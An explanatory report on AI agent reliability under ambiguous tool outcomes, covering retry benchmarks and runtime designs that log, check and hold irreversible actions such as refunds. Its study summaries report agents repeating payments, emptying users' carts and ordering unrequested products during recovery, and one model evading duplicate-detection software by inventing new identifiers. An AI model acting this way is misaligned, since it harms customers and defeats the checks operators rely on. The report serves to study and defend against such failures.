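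Weaker models often fail to follow up on an ambiguous status. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models with downloadable weights on twelve tasks in which an operation returned such a status. The models completed 70 of 180 tasks under normal conditions, 67 when the status was ambiguous but the operation had taken effect, and 14 when it had not. An agent could complete the task by simply carrying on if the operation had already worked, so the 67 completions don't show that the models recovered well. In 235 of the 310 episodes where the ambiguous status came up, the agent neither queried the affected record successfully nor retried successfully. These models failed most of the tasks even without a fault, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models.

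### One line in the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested how little it takes to change such a decision. In RetryBench, the model reads a description of a timed-out request and makes a single choice. For this experiment, the description was complete, with the original key, a statement that the service would honour it for 24 hours, and a warning that other keys offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly chose to retry with the original key 40 times out of 40.

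The researchers then added one line with a second, useless key. Luna still chose correctly in 39 of 40 cases when the key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". In 11 of the other 30 cases, it retried with the useless key, which risks a duplicate, and in 19 it left the matter unresolved. With new phrasings, Luna chose correctly in 27 of 120 cases when the line described a recovery key and in 113 of 120 when it used a neutral term. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly all 40 times with each of the original wordings.

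A stray key could reach a real agent through a log or a retrieved example. But the test covers only four invented tasks, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it shows that such an effect exists but not how common it is. The order of the options also affected the models' choices, though it should have no bearing on a refund policy. In a second experiment without any key, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first.

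Good answers to single questions don't guarantee good behaviour over a whole task either, because an agent that declines to act at one step can still send the request at the next. In another RetryBench test, GPT-5.6 Sol chose "unresolved" all 128 times. The same model created duplicates in 65% of LIMBO's late-commit episodes, where it could take up to 40 steps. The tasks and settings differ, so comparing the two results doesn't measure a decline.

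### Failures in the agent's own code

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the fault. Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that agents had caused themselves, using recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated apps such as an online shop. A block of code may add a product to the cart, save an address and then fail on the third call. The first two changes remain when the agent sees the error, rewrites the block and runs it again.

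Trofimov and Novikov identified 1,917 candidate failures in 13,988 runs and sampled 200 of them. They replayed each one and compared the app's database before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. In 143 cases they could confirm from the database that part of the block had taken effect and determine what followed. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of these. After weighting for the sampling method, they estimate that recovery does harm in 24.6% of such cases, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. None of the 30 agents had repaired the damage by the end of the run.

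Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect. In four others, the agent destroyed something that already existed, such as the contents of the user's shopping cart. In the remaining six, it made a new change that the task did not call for, such as ordering the wrong product. Software that checks for repeated calls would miss many of these harmful recoveries. The rule that Trofimov and Novikov tried found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all harmful recoveries in the wider sample.

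Keys would not stop all of it either. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that if the software around the agent had derived each key from the content of the call, the keys would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But in 30 episodes, they would also have matched writes that the task required. For instance, an agent that has emptied a cart may need to add the same product again, and a key derived from the content makes that look like a repeat.

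In these cases the agent could have checked the outcome by querying the shop, which would have shown the cart already filled. Roughly one recovery in four did harm anyway, which weakens the claim that models handle uncertainty that a check can resolve. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because a single setup of gpt-oss-20b supplied 77 of the 143 cases, only 9 of the 200 sampled failures involve models from 2026, and nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping app. Two language models did the first labelling, which a human author then audited. Some of the wrong purchases may also be ordinary planning errors that would have happened without the failure.

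### How much to leave to the model

None of these percentages is a rate of duplicates in production, because the researchers chose how often things went wrong. If one call in 10,000 ended in a late commit, a duplicate rate of 56% would mean one duplicate in about 18,000 calls. Li also assumed the spread of delays up to two hours, and the success of a one-hour wait depends on that assumption. LIMBO's tasks are fairly short, and a longer workflow gives a fault more chances to occur. Comparisons within one kind of fault are more reliable, because every model ran in the same simulated world with the same fault.

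Those comparisons are reasonable evidence for optimism about models. The best models nearly always recover from a lost answer, and they are improving even on late commits, where GPT-6 Astra created duplicates in 25% of episodes, compared with 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the LinkedIn task that Claude got wrong, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator instead of posting again. A better model can learn to stop like this, but without a key or a known time limit it cannot both finish the task and be sure of avoiding a duplicate. For double deliveries, the newest models did no better than GPT-5.4 mini.

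If stopping is the right move, ordinary code can make it more consistently than a model. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, behind a wrapper that checks the outcome before any retry. On a task that included a welcome message, with the highest rate of faults, duplicates fell from 72% to 20%. The baseline was weak because its instructions told the model to retry without checking. In a separate, more informative run, a wrapper that checked and then never retried completed about 80% of tasks, with duplicates in 20%, while one that retried when the check found nothing completed about 72%, with duplicates in 28%. With one model and one task, that gap is too small to rank the two, but there was no sign that never retrying reduced task completion.

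It is sensible to let the model investigate and propose actions while code decides whether a write may go out. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, tested this arrangement with two locally run models. A shared check blocked any action that could do harm in a situation the evidence had not ruled out. When prompted to consider the evidence, the models reached a provably safe completion in 9 of 58 cases, and this rose to 30 when a planning program also recommended the next step. The planner had a full list of the ways each simulated service could behave, which a real runtime rarely has. In a separate test, simple rules with no language model completed 28 of 37 tasks under the same kind of check. Zhu and colleagues accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result when nothing can distinguish a pending effect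 from a finished one.

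## Building a runtime that records, checks and only then repeats

Ordinary code can decide whether a write may go out only if it has a record of what it has already sent, and that record has to survive a crash. Databases have long kept such records. *LogAct* (2026), which proposes running agents from a shared log, explains that a database logs a description of each transaction before changing the stored data, so that it can redo or undo the change after a crash. An agent's runtime can keep a similar log but can't use it to undo actions, because tool calls follow no common format and change systems that other organisations run. The log can only show which actions the runtime has to look up.

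### The steps in order

For each write, the runtime identifies the intended action, records it, checks that policy allows it, marks it as in progress, sends it and records the result. After a crash, before taking on new work, the runtime queries the service about every action it may have sent.

```
perform(action):
    lock action.id                      # one worker per action
    rec = log.find(action.id)
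    if rec exists and its details differ from action.details:
        report a conflict and stop
    if rec does not exist:
        rec = save(action.id, action.details, new random key, INTENDED)
    return advance(rec)

advance(rec):
    if rec is DONE, FAILED or REFUSED: return rec.result
    if rec is IN PROGRESS:              # a request may have left
        query the service about this action
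        if the effect exists:           save DONE and return
        if it can never happen:         save FAILED and return
        if no valid key protects it:    hold and return
    if the policy check refuses:
        save REFUSED if rec is INTENDED, otherwise hold; return
    save IN PROGRESS and wait for the disk
    answer = send rec.details with rec.key
    if answer settles the outcome:      save DONE or FAILED
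    else: advance(rec) again later, up to a limit, then hold

on restart:
    make sure the old process has stopped
    advance every unfinished rec, then accept new work
```

For the $200 refund, the identity might be "complaint 4711, broken lamp, refund". The runtime saves it with the order number, the amount and a new key. The policy check reads these saved details, so the model can't get one refund approved and then send a different one. FAILED means there is evidence that the request had no effect and never will have one. Trying again after that requires a new key, because the service may return the stored failure for the old one.

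The runtime has to wait for its records to reach the disk before it sends anything, because the restart procedure treats INTENDED as proof that no request has left. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions and tests for the software around a model, distinguishes two ways of saving a record. Handing it to the operating system protects it if the process dies, but only forcing it onto the storage device, which is slower, protects it from a power cut. Joshi's own program, Crewroom, just hands records to the operating system. If a power cut erased the IN PROGRESS entry after the refund request had gone out, the restarted runtime would send the request again. The saved key would still prevent a duplicate refund, but if the power cut had erased the key too, the runtime would create a new one and the customer could get $400.

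*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend their own software, uses the same order. It stores each record before anything that record authorizes leaves the process.

### A crash at each point

| The runtime crashes | Last entry on disk | What is known | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before saving the intent | None | No request has left | Let the agent propose the refund again |
| Before or during the policy check | INTENDED | No request has left | Run the check and continue |
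| After the check, before the next entry is on disk | INTENDED | No request has left | Run the check again, as permission may have changed |
| After saving IN PROGRESS, before sending | IN PROGRESS | A request may have left | Query the service, which finds nothing; resend with the same key, or hold |
| While the request is in transit or in a queue | IN PROGRESS | A request may have left | Query the service, which finds nothing; resend with the same key, or hold |
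| After the refund, before the answer arrives | IN PROGRESS | A request may have left | Query the service, which finds the refund unless its list lags; save DONE |
| After the answer arrives, before saving it | IN PROGRESS | A request may have left | Query the service, which finds the refund unless its list lags; save DONE |
| After saving the result | DONE | The refund exists | Return the saved result and go on to the email |

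Four of these crashes leave the same entry, so the runtime has to restart the same way after each one. Without a valid key, it has to hold the refund whenever the query finds nothing, even if it never sent the request.

*KedgeFlow* lists five similar crash intervals, derived from its code and not from crash experiments. One shows why the restart procedure must first make sure that the old process has stopped. If that process is still running, it may send a request just after the restart procedure reads in the log that the request has not been sent. Joshi describes two safeguards. A lock file can identify the one process allowed to write to the log, or that process can hold a lease that expires and check it at every write. A process could still check its lease, freeze, and send the request when it resumes. Even then, the customer would get only one refund, provided that both processes use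 the key from the log and the service honours it.

Late commits can also happen without a network, because a tool on the same machine can keep running after the runtime crashes. This happened in some of the programs Joshi examined. In all three crash tests of Crewroom, commands stopped when the program crashed. But in all three tests where Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion", while the command ran to the end and made its change.

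The runtime also has to give the model a result for the interrupted call. Crewroom returns "outcome unknown, check before repeating", even for calls that never started. That is safe but causes unnecessary checks. A runtime that saves INTENDED and IN PROGRESS separately can return "not run" when the log proves the call never started.

### Recovery without replay

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three cases for recovery. If no saved intent exists, the operation never reached the outside service. If an intent exists and the runtime can certify that it had not started sending, recovery repairs the local records, abandons the intent and releases the permissions reserved for it. The repair code cannot call the service. If sending may have begun, the outcome stays unknown unless someone has written a reconciliation hook for that service, which is code that can look up a receipt or other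 evidence.

Agent libOS does not resend an operation just because the runtime has restarted, which is more cautious than the pseudocode above. If a service honours keys as Li's Proposition 2 requires, resending with the original key is safe, and not resending leaves some actions unfinished for no gain. The cautious rule makes more sense for a general-purpose runtime, which can't rely on every service to honour keys this way.

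Permissions need the same care as requests. Suppose a manager has approved one refund. Agent libOS reserves that approval before sending the request and uses it up if the outcome is unknown, so the agent can't use it for a second refund. It restores the approval only if the request was definitely never sent. At startup it therefore has to settle outstanding effects before it clears old reservations. *KedgeFlow* requires a new approval even when the request is known not to have been sent. This adds some approvals, but it prevents a mistaken "not sent" from making an old permission usable again.

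Many agent systems can also return an agent to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the agent's memory but does not reverse the $200 refund. If the restore also removed the log entries written since the checkpoint, the agent could issue the refund again with no sign that anything was wrong. Agent libOS keeps its history of external effects when it restores a checkpoint.

### Where the identity and the key come from

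The log and the key help only if two requests for the same refund carry the same identity. Models don't supply that identity reliably, although those in Li's LIMBO tests usually reused a key they had already attached. In one variant of their pilot, Trofimov and Novikov supplied correct identifiers for the writes that had already gone through. Their software flagged three attempts to repeat completed work, and each time the model bypassed it by making up a new identifier. Forcing the model to send every write through the labelling software didn't help either. Recovery caused harm in 7 of 17 cases with this rule and 5 of 17 without it, a difference too small to be meaningful.

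Deriving the key from the content of the call can also give two separate requests the same key. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for companies' internal tools, computes the key from selected input parameters and returns the stored result if the same key arrives again within 24 hours. Suppose two $100 lamps in one order arrive broken, and the agent requests two refunds of $100. If the selected parameters are the order number and the amount, both requests have the same key. The service pays once but returns success twice, so the customer is still owed $100. If the model instead repeats one request with a slightly different amount, the key changes and the service may pay twice.

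In Trofimov and Novikov's recorded runs, content-based keys would have matched writes that the tasks required. They would also have missed copies of one address that a model kept creating under new names, unless the comparison ignored the name and street. But a key that ignores those fields treats any two new addresses as the same.

Basing an action's identity on the obligation it fulfils is safer. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system that validates workflows proposed by agents, gives the example of an agent that tries to pay a hotel deposit twice by changing only the payment provider's key. The system ties the payment to the deposit for that booking, so it recognises the second payment as a duplicate and either rejects it or sends it for reconciliation. For refunds, the tool can require a complaint number and an item number. Where no such number exists, the runtime can refuse any further refund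 on an order while an earlier one is unsettled. This sometimes delays a legitimate second refund until the first is settled.

Software can make the same mistake as the model. In the system that Shaw tested, a key protects against repeated requests for a policy decision. The system saves the decision in one database transaction and marks the key as used in another, and an error between the two releases the key. Each evaluation creates a new event number, so Shaw concluded from reading the code that a retry would then record the same call twice. No duplicate occurred in the tests, although a database crash once created the conditions for one. Putting both steps in one transaction would fix the problem.

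A team that owns the service can do this for the effect itself. In *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), the service inserts a unique identifier in the same transaction as the effect. If two copies of a request arrive together, the second waits for the first. If the first commits and the contents match, the second gets the first's receipt. If the first fails, its entry disappears and the second may execute. The service also permanently records which contents belong to the identifier, so nobody can reuse it for a different request after a failure.

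### A test of each safeguard

Xu's *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* removed safeguards from such a runtime to see what each contributed. The runtime changed records in a simulated service, which kept its own list of effects separate from the runtime's log. The runtime could add an alert, create or update a ticket, or move a case to its next status if its current status was the expected one. Xu collected 96 responses from two language models to 24 constructed cases, then replayed them during the tests instead of running the models, to keep the inputs identical.

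The evaluation ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. On each system, 4,000 trials had no fault, 2,250 tested the main faults, 1,075 tested versions with a part removed, and 188 tested recovery. The ten kinds of fault included invalid permission, crashes before and after the effect, lost or delayed responses, repeated delivery, storage errors and tampering with the evidence.

Xu compared four configurations. The first column of results counts effects without valid permission, and the second counts repeated effects after crashes or repeated delivery. These counts are the same on both systems. The last two columns give operations per second in trials without faults.

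| Configuration | Unauthorized effects | Repeated effects | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open, nothing durable | 100/100 | 117/200 | 20.57 | 318.81 |
| Fail-closed authorization | 0/100 | 117/200 | 21.50 | 319.16 |
| Durable authorization and an ordinary log | 0/100 | 117/200 | 11.65 | 163.21 |
| Full runtime | 0/100 | 0/200 | 3.00 | 41.94 |

Refusing actions without valid permission blocked every unauthorized effect and did not measurably reduce throughput. It did nothing to prevent duplicates, and neither did adding an ordinary log. The full runtime also reserved each action before sending it, used keys that the service checked, reconciled uncertain outcomes and sealed its evidence against tampering.

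Xu could not verify that the faults had occurred in the original trials meant to lose or delay responses, so those trials could not be used to count duplicates. A supplementary run with better instruments produced repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials for each simpler configuration and none for the full runtime. Every repeated alert and ticket update created another effect, but the service rejected every repeated status change because the case no longer had the expected status. Not all of these duplicates would matter in practice, since updating a ticket twice can leave it with the same contents.

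Xu then removed one group of safeguards at a time from the full runtime:

- Without the records of reservation and completion, all 170 effects in the relevant trials were orphaned, meaning that they existed at the service but the runtime had no final record of them. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full runtime. There were still no duplicates, probably because the service continued to check keys.
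- Without reconciliation, there were no duplicates either, but all 100 known cases of a crash after the effect remained ambiguous. The full runtime resolved all 100.
- Without sealing, the runtime detected none of 89 known changes to its evidence, while the full runtime detected all 89.

The study takes its title from the result without reconciliation, in which the keys protected the service from repeated effects but the runtime still had no evidence of what had happened. The runtime's design contributed to this, because when somebody requested an unfinished action again, it reported the action as ambiguous instead of resending it. Resending with the original key might have settled these cases too, but none of the configurations did so.

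On Linux, the full runtime completed one operation every 24 milliseconds on average instead of every 3, which hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for each model response. On Windows, where the test wrote to an external USB drive, the full runtime was about 91 milliseconds slower at the median and about 1.5 seconds slower at the 99th percentile. It also stored about 10 kilobytes more per action. Xu did not measure how much each safeguard slowed the runtime, so we can't tell from these figures whether leaving out the sealing, for example, would recover most of the speed.

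Failing closed also reduced availability. Xu caused storage errors at four points while the runtime was saving its evidence, with 25 trials at each. At three of the points, all 25 actions remained unresolved, for a total of 75 out of 100. The runtime saves this evidence after calling the service, so refusing to finish does not stop the effect. A refund could have reached the customer correctly and still be listed as unsettled.

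The differences between configurations are clear, but they come from one program on one machine at a time. The 96 responses contained only 42 distinct proposed actions, so the hundreds of trials were not all independent. Xu also built the simulated service, which had to honour the keys for the safeguards to work. Each key was a hash of the action's identity and its details, so changing the refund from $200 to $180 would produce a new key. Xu's service separately checked which action each key belonged to, but an ordinary payment service might treat the new key as a new refund. With other services, using a random key saved with the action's identity avoids this.

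### Holding effects back and cancelling them

When a workflow step fails, the runtime has to deal with the steps that have already succeeded. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem described sagas, which divide a long job into separate steps and give each a compensating action. In *Atomix*'s example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the car reservation fails, a saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. But the saga can't recover a cancellation fee, or unsend the confirmation if the agent has already emailed it.

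*Atomix* therefore holds emails and other irreversible actions until the rest of the workflow has succeeded. It makes the reservations immediately, because the agent needs the real confirmations to continue. For the email, the agent gets only a notice that it is queued. If the workflow fails, *Atomix* discards the email and cancels the reservations, starting with those that depend on others.

*Atomix* tests this by making workflows fail in five ways, with 100 trials each, and counting the emails that still went out. All 500 went out without a transaction system, 400 with saga-style compensation, 200 with replay from a checkpoint, and none with *Atomix*. In a separate control, *Atomix* delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods also released no invalid emails, but they needed more code for each tool. When the email was deliberately labelled as reversible, *Atomix*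 released 300 of the 500, so the protection depends on somebody classifying each tool correctly.

Staging also stops helping once release begins. *Atomix* releases irreversible actions one after another, and if a later one fails permanently, it can only record a partial commit and stop. If the mail server does not respond when the runtime releases an email, it is unclear whether the email was sent, just as it would be without staging, so the email still needs an identity and a key. *Atomix* has tested its protection against duplicates only within a single process.

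Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, combine staging with a reversible working copy of local files. The agent can edit and delete files there without changing the originals, while messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. Before committing, Cordon checks the whole set of changes and writes a manifest of what it is about to do. After a crash, its next step depends on how far it got:

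- If it had prepared the work but not executed anything, it aborts.
- If commands were partly complete, a person reviews the case, because the runtime cannot prove how far they got.
- If it was still checking the changes, it checks them again.
- If it had written the manifest, it finishes the local changes when the files still match and otherwise rolls them back.
- If it had already sent an external action, it resends the action only with evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete.

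In Chen and colleagues' tests, rolling back local files took a median of about 4 milliseconds, and work could resume afterwards in all 15 checks. Cordon can roll back only changes that pass through its working copy. It can't undo a command that changes a remote database directly or a message the outbox has released.

Compensation is a new write with its own risks. A request to cancel the hotel can time out just as the booking did, so the runtime has to give it an identity, record it, check it against policy and send it with a key. Before it compensates, the runtime needs evidence that the booking exists and that no late attempt can create another one. A designer can reduce the need for compensation by putting reversible steps first and irreversible ones last, as in the booking example.

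### Testing by killing the runtime

To test this, a team needs a simulated service that keeps its own list of effects and can delay a request, lose a response or deliver a request twice. The runtime may read that list only through the queries it would use in production. For each row of the crash table, the test kills the runtime at that point, restarts it and compares the runtime's record with the service's list.

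| Runtime's record | Effects at the service | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DONE | 1 | Correct |
| DONE | 0 | Omission, with nothing left to prompt a check |
| INTENDED, FAILED or REFUSED | 1 or more | The record is wrong, and a new attempt may create a duplicate |
| IN PROGRESS or held | 0 or 1 | Safe so far, but unfinished |
| Any | 2 or more | Duplicate |

The kill has to stop the process immediately, with no time to clean up. Killing only the process leaves the operating system free to finish writing to disk, so to test for lost writes, the team can run the runtime in a virtual machine and cut the machine's power. Joshi also recommends starting two copies on one log, killing one and starting a third. A single successful run proves little, because some faults depend on timing and appear only occasionally. One of Crewroom's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the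 cause. Joshi suggests thirty repetitions for the phases most prone to races.

The test must also confirm that each fault happened. Xu had to set aside 500 trials on each system because nothing showed whether the response had been lost or delayed as planned. A simulated service can record when it received the request, acted on it and withheld the response.

After the restart, the test should still include requests sent before it. Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, paused a file write before its deadline and let a retry succeed. The paused write then resumed, emptied the file and wrote the same contents again. The file was correct after the retry and at the end, but empty in between, when another program could have read it. A test that checked only the final state would have missed this. The test therefore has to release the delayed request after the retry succeeds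 and read the service's state after each remaining step.

Finally, the team has to count unfinished work as well as duplicates, because a runtime that always stops would never send a duplicate. Li ran 27 checks in which the original response never arrived. Blind retries completed nine workflows but broke an already confirmed result in three of them. A rule that required the original response completed none. A selective rule, which retried only when the tool's known behaviour made a late first attempt harmless, completed six without breaking any confirmed results. Li chose this small set of cases to test particular mechanisms, so the results are not failure rates for real tools.

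## Holding an unsettled action and releasing it safely

A held action is one that the runtime has stopped and set aside because its outcome is unknown. Holding it prevents duplicates, but a person or program eventually has to settle it. The designer has to decide how much other work to stop along with it and what ends the hold.

### How much to stop

Suppose an agent has requested the $200 refund for a broken lamp and received no answer. The customer sees no money and opens a chat with the shop, where a second agent takes over the complaint. The second agent proposes a $200 refund under a new idempotency key, so the payment service will treat it as a separate refund.

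| What the runtime stops | Second agent's refund for the same lamp | Unrelated work that has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| The unanswered request | Goes out; customer may get $400 | None |
| The request, the email and the closing of the ticket | Goes out; customer may get $400 | None |
| All refunds on the order | Waits | A refund for another broken item |
| All refunds to the customer | Waits | Refunds on the customer's other orders |
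| Everything the first agent does | Goes out; customer may get $400 | The first agent's other customers |
| Every agent in the shop | Waits | Everything |

Stopping the whole first agent sounds cautious, but it delays that agent's other customers and still lets the second agent pay.

*HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposed set of rules for companies that switch between AI agents, nevertheless starts from roughly this kind of hold. By default, an unknown outcome blocks every action in the same run (one defined piece of work) that reads protected data or changes an outside system. A runtime can't detect every repeat by its key, so it must block them all unless it has a tested description of the operation that lists the conflicts, such as which other purchases could duplicate an unsettled order. The agent's own account of whether two actions are related is not enough. Majid acknowledges that a run-wide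 hold can delay unrelated tasks and that two separate runs could still produce the same effect.

For the shop, holding the order is better than holding the run. The runtime can block further refunds on that order while still letting agents answer questions about it, and the block applies to any agent that checks the same list of holds. The email and the ticket also have to wait.

The hold also has to stay in place when a different agent takes over. In Majid's example, an agent sends a purchase order, the connection fails, and the company switches to another provider's agent. The new agent proposes the same purchase under a new identifier. The runtime blocks this second proposal until a query finds the first order, then marks the proposal as superseded.

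Switching to another service can cause the same problem. AWS's *Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends giving agents a fallback chain, from the primary tool to a secondary one and eventually to a manual process, and lists halting without a fallback as a mistake. That is good advice for a search tool, but when the outcome of a refund is unknown, the chain should skip the second payment provider and go straight to a person.

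Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, used scripted requests and simulated suppliers to compare their own runtime, which stops after an unclear outcome, with a policy of always trying the next supplier. When a supplier had acted but its reply was lost, the retry policy duplicated the effect in all 50 trials, while the runtime created no duplicates. When the supplier timed out before acting, the retry policy safely completed all 50 requests, while the runtime completed none because it can't distinguish this timeout from the first kind.

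They also killed the runtime after the effect had occurred and restarted it with a different preferred supplier. With records only in memory, the runtime lost the pending request and created a duplicate at the new supplier in all ten trials. With records on disk, it returned to the original supplier in all ten, but this prevented a duplicate only in the five where the supplier recognised the repeated request.

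### What databases do with transactions in doubt

Databases place their holds on the data. In two-phase commit, each participant promises that it can commit, then waits for the coordinator's decision. According to Teradata's *In-Doubt Resolution*, a participant that fails before making this promise rolls back its changes, and one that has already logged the order to commit goes ahead with the commit. A participant that fails between those points is in doubt and may not commit or roll back on its own, because the coordinator could have decided either way.

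The participant keeps its locks while it waits. Oracle's *In-Doubt Transactions* explains that the database blocks reads as well as writes of the locked data, and that a background process settles the transaction once the machine, network or software works again. A lock on a row stops every transaction that needs the row, whichever program started it. Similarly, a hold on all refunds for an order stops them no matter which program requests them.

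If the fault lasts, an administrator can force the transaction to commit or roll back. Oracle's *Deciding How to Handle In-Doubt Transactions* reserves this for when the transaction locks data or ties up storage for undo records that others need, or when nobody can repair the fault in an acceptable time. These conditions concern the harm done by waiting and don't make the administrator's choice more likely to be correct.

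Some participants that have made their promise can also commit or roll back without waiting for the coordinator. Engineers call this a heuristic decision. Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* explains that participants may otherwise stay blocked indefinitely, which some applications can't tolerate. A participant that decides alone must record what it did, so that it can respond if the coordinator returns. If the coordinator made the same choice, there is no conflict.

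If the choices differ, the databases can end up inconsistent. HCL Software's *Independent actions that result in heuristic decisions* describes a server that reports it can commit and then rolls back, while the coordinator tells all participants to commit. Micro Focus' *Managing heuristic decisions* gives an example in which an inventory database and a customer database both vote to commit. The customer database commits, but the inventory database makes its own decision and returns an error. The product keeps a separate log of such cases, which administrators must not edit.

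| Heuristic outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Commit | The coordinator chose to roll back, but every participant had committed |
| Rollback | The coordinator chose to commit, but every participant had rolled back |
| Mixed | Some participants committed and others rolled back |
| Hazard | Some results are unknown, and the known ones agree |

Atomikos, which makes transaction software, advises that the first two need no repair because the participants agree with each other. But Red Hat's *About Heuristic Outcomes* warns that heuristic outcomes usually need human intervention. That caution is justified for agents. If every database has committed a refund but the agent has been told it was rolled back, the agent may well request it again.

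A support worker who marks an unanswered refund as failed to unblock the order is making a heuristic decision. The refund may still go through later, and the shop's records would then disagree with the payment company's ledger. The runtime should record the worker's decision separately, leave the original outcome as unknown, and keep querying the payment service.

### Automatic lookup, then a person

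To release a hold, the runtime first runs the same automatic lookup it uses after a crash. If the lookup finds nothing and no valid idempotency key permits a resend, the hold stays in place and the runtime tries again later.

In Li's simulations with unpredictable delays, half of the late requests took more than about nine minutes to take effect, so a lookup ten minutes after the request would still miss nearly half of them. The runtime should repeat the lookup at growing intervals, for example after one minute, ten minutes, an hour and two hours, and then pass the case to a person.

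That person needs more than a button marked "retry". For the refund, with a service that does not accept keys, the screen might show this:

| Item | Held refund, 14:05 |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Request sent at 12:00, no answer; the latest lookup, at 14:00, found no refund; the list lags by two minutes |
| Possible states | The request has failed for good, is still in a queue, or took effect after 13:58 |
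| Cost of waiting | The customer is still missing $200 and may complain again |
| Cost of refunding again | The shop loses $200 if the first request takes effect |
| Cost of closing the case as paid | The customer loses $200 if it never does |
| Where to find out more | The payment company, which may be able to find the request and cancel it |

Once evidence settles the outcome, the runtime should reassess each blocked proposal, as Majid requires, rather than release them all. If it turns out that the first refund was issued, the second agent's refund for the same lamp is no longer needed. A refund for another broken item on the order may go ahead, but only after a new policy check.

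### Overrides, records and silence

When nobody can get the evidence and waiting does real harm, Majid allows an authorised person to let specified work proceed despite the doubt. There must be a record of who decided, on what authority, what the exception covers and what evidence supported it. The first action's status stays "unknown", and nobody may resend the old request under its old key. If the shop decides to issue the refund again, that is a new action with its own approval and a link to the first, so staff can find the duplicate if both refunds go through.

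Agents should not be able to grant these exceptions. The support worker on the phone is also poorly placed to grant them, because a hold that is working correctly can look like a fault, as the signalling did at Bad Aibling. A shop could let support workers add evidence but reserve overrides for a supervisor who isn't dealing with the customer. A reasonable test for that supervisor, adapted from Oracle's conditions, is whether the hold is blocking something that matters and there is no prospect of settling the action in time.

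The log needs to connect these steps. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes separate records for the request, the decision (including who made it), and the result, all linked by one request number. After an approval, the result can only be "executed" or "error", and a network failure counts as an error. This is risky after a timeout, because a reader could take "error" to mean that no money moved. A log for irreversible actions also needs an "unknown" result, and a later entry showing how it was settled and on what evidence.

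If nobody responds to a held case, the system must not treat the silence as permission. Zhang's Agent libOS marks a task with an unknown effect as needing attention and does not continue it automatically. A deadline is still useful, but missing it should escalate the case to another person, such as a supervisor after an hour and the head of payments after four. In the meantime, the shop can tell the customer that it is checking the refund, which is true whether or not the refund went through.

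A manager can also decide in advance what happens if an action is still unsettled at its deadline. For example, the rule might be that the shop pays again if a refund under $20 is unsettled after three days. The log entry should then include the rule and the name of the manager who approved it, rather than present the payment as a decision on the individual case.

A deadline can also release reserved money by mistake. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), a draft standard for authorising agents' actions, reserves part of a spending budget when it permits an action and keeps it reserved until a report arrives. Abandoned permissions could tie up the whole budget, so a permission can carry a deadline. If the deadline passes without a report, the system logs the expiry, cancels the permission and frees the reserved amount. But the software may have crashed after sending the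 refund, in which case the $200 is gone although the budget shows it as available. If a request may have been sent, it is safer to keep the money reserved until a lookup shows whether it went through.

### Actions that must stay available

A hold can be dangerous if it blocks actions that limit harm. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate that checks each action of a robot controlled by a language model against a mission signed by its operator. The gate refuses ordinary actions if the mission has expired, information about the robot's state is out of date, or the checking software fails. Without an exception for stop commands, a broken clock could prevent a moving robot from obeying a command to stop.

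Chepuri and Srivastava therefore propose authorising a few emergency actions in advance: stopping motion, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for human help. A separate policy allows each one only in narrowly defined conditions. If the gate crashes, the robot must not carry out whatever the model proposes.

The conditions matter because an action that sounds protective can be wrong or open to abuse. An attacker could use false warnings to keep a robot from working. In an early test, the gate let a robot return to base because the policy didn't require its battery to be low. After the researchers added that condition, the gate rejected the same action. Their experiments tested the checks on missions, but not how the emergency actions work while the gate is down.

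A shop's runtime needs a similar short list of actions it can still take during a hold: querying the payment service, suspending an agent, withdrawing its access to the payment tool and calling a member of staff. Majid permits lookups during a hold as long as they can't repeat the uncertain effect and don't rely on it having succeeded. The list should not include charging the customer $200 to reverse the refund without checking whether the refund went through.

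### How long the queue gets

Suppose the payment service stops responding for ten minutes while agents send two irreversible writes a second. That leaves 1,200 held actions. If staff spend 15 minutes on each, the outage creates 300 hours of work, or about seven and a half weeks for one person working full time.

| Share settled by automatic lookup | Cases left | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,200 | 300 hours |
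| 60% | 480 | 120 hours |
| 90% | 120 | 30 hours |
| 98% | 24 | 6 hours |

At 98%, three people can clear the queue in two hours. Reaching 98% requires a service that can either confirm that a request has failed for good or accept the original keys so that the runtime can safely resend it. Suppose 720 of the requests took effect and 480 never will. A lookup that can only confirm existing refunds would settle the 720 and leave 480 cases, or 120 hours of work.

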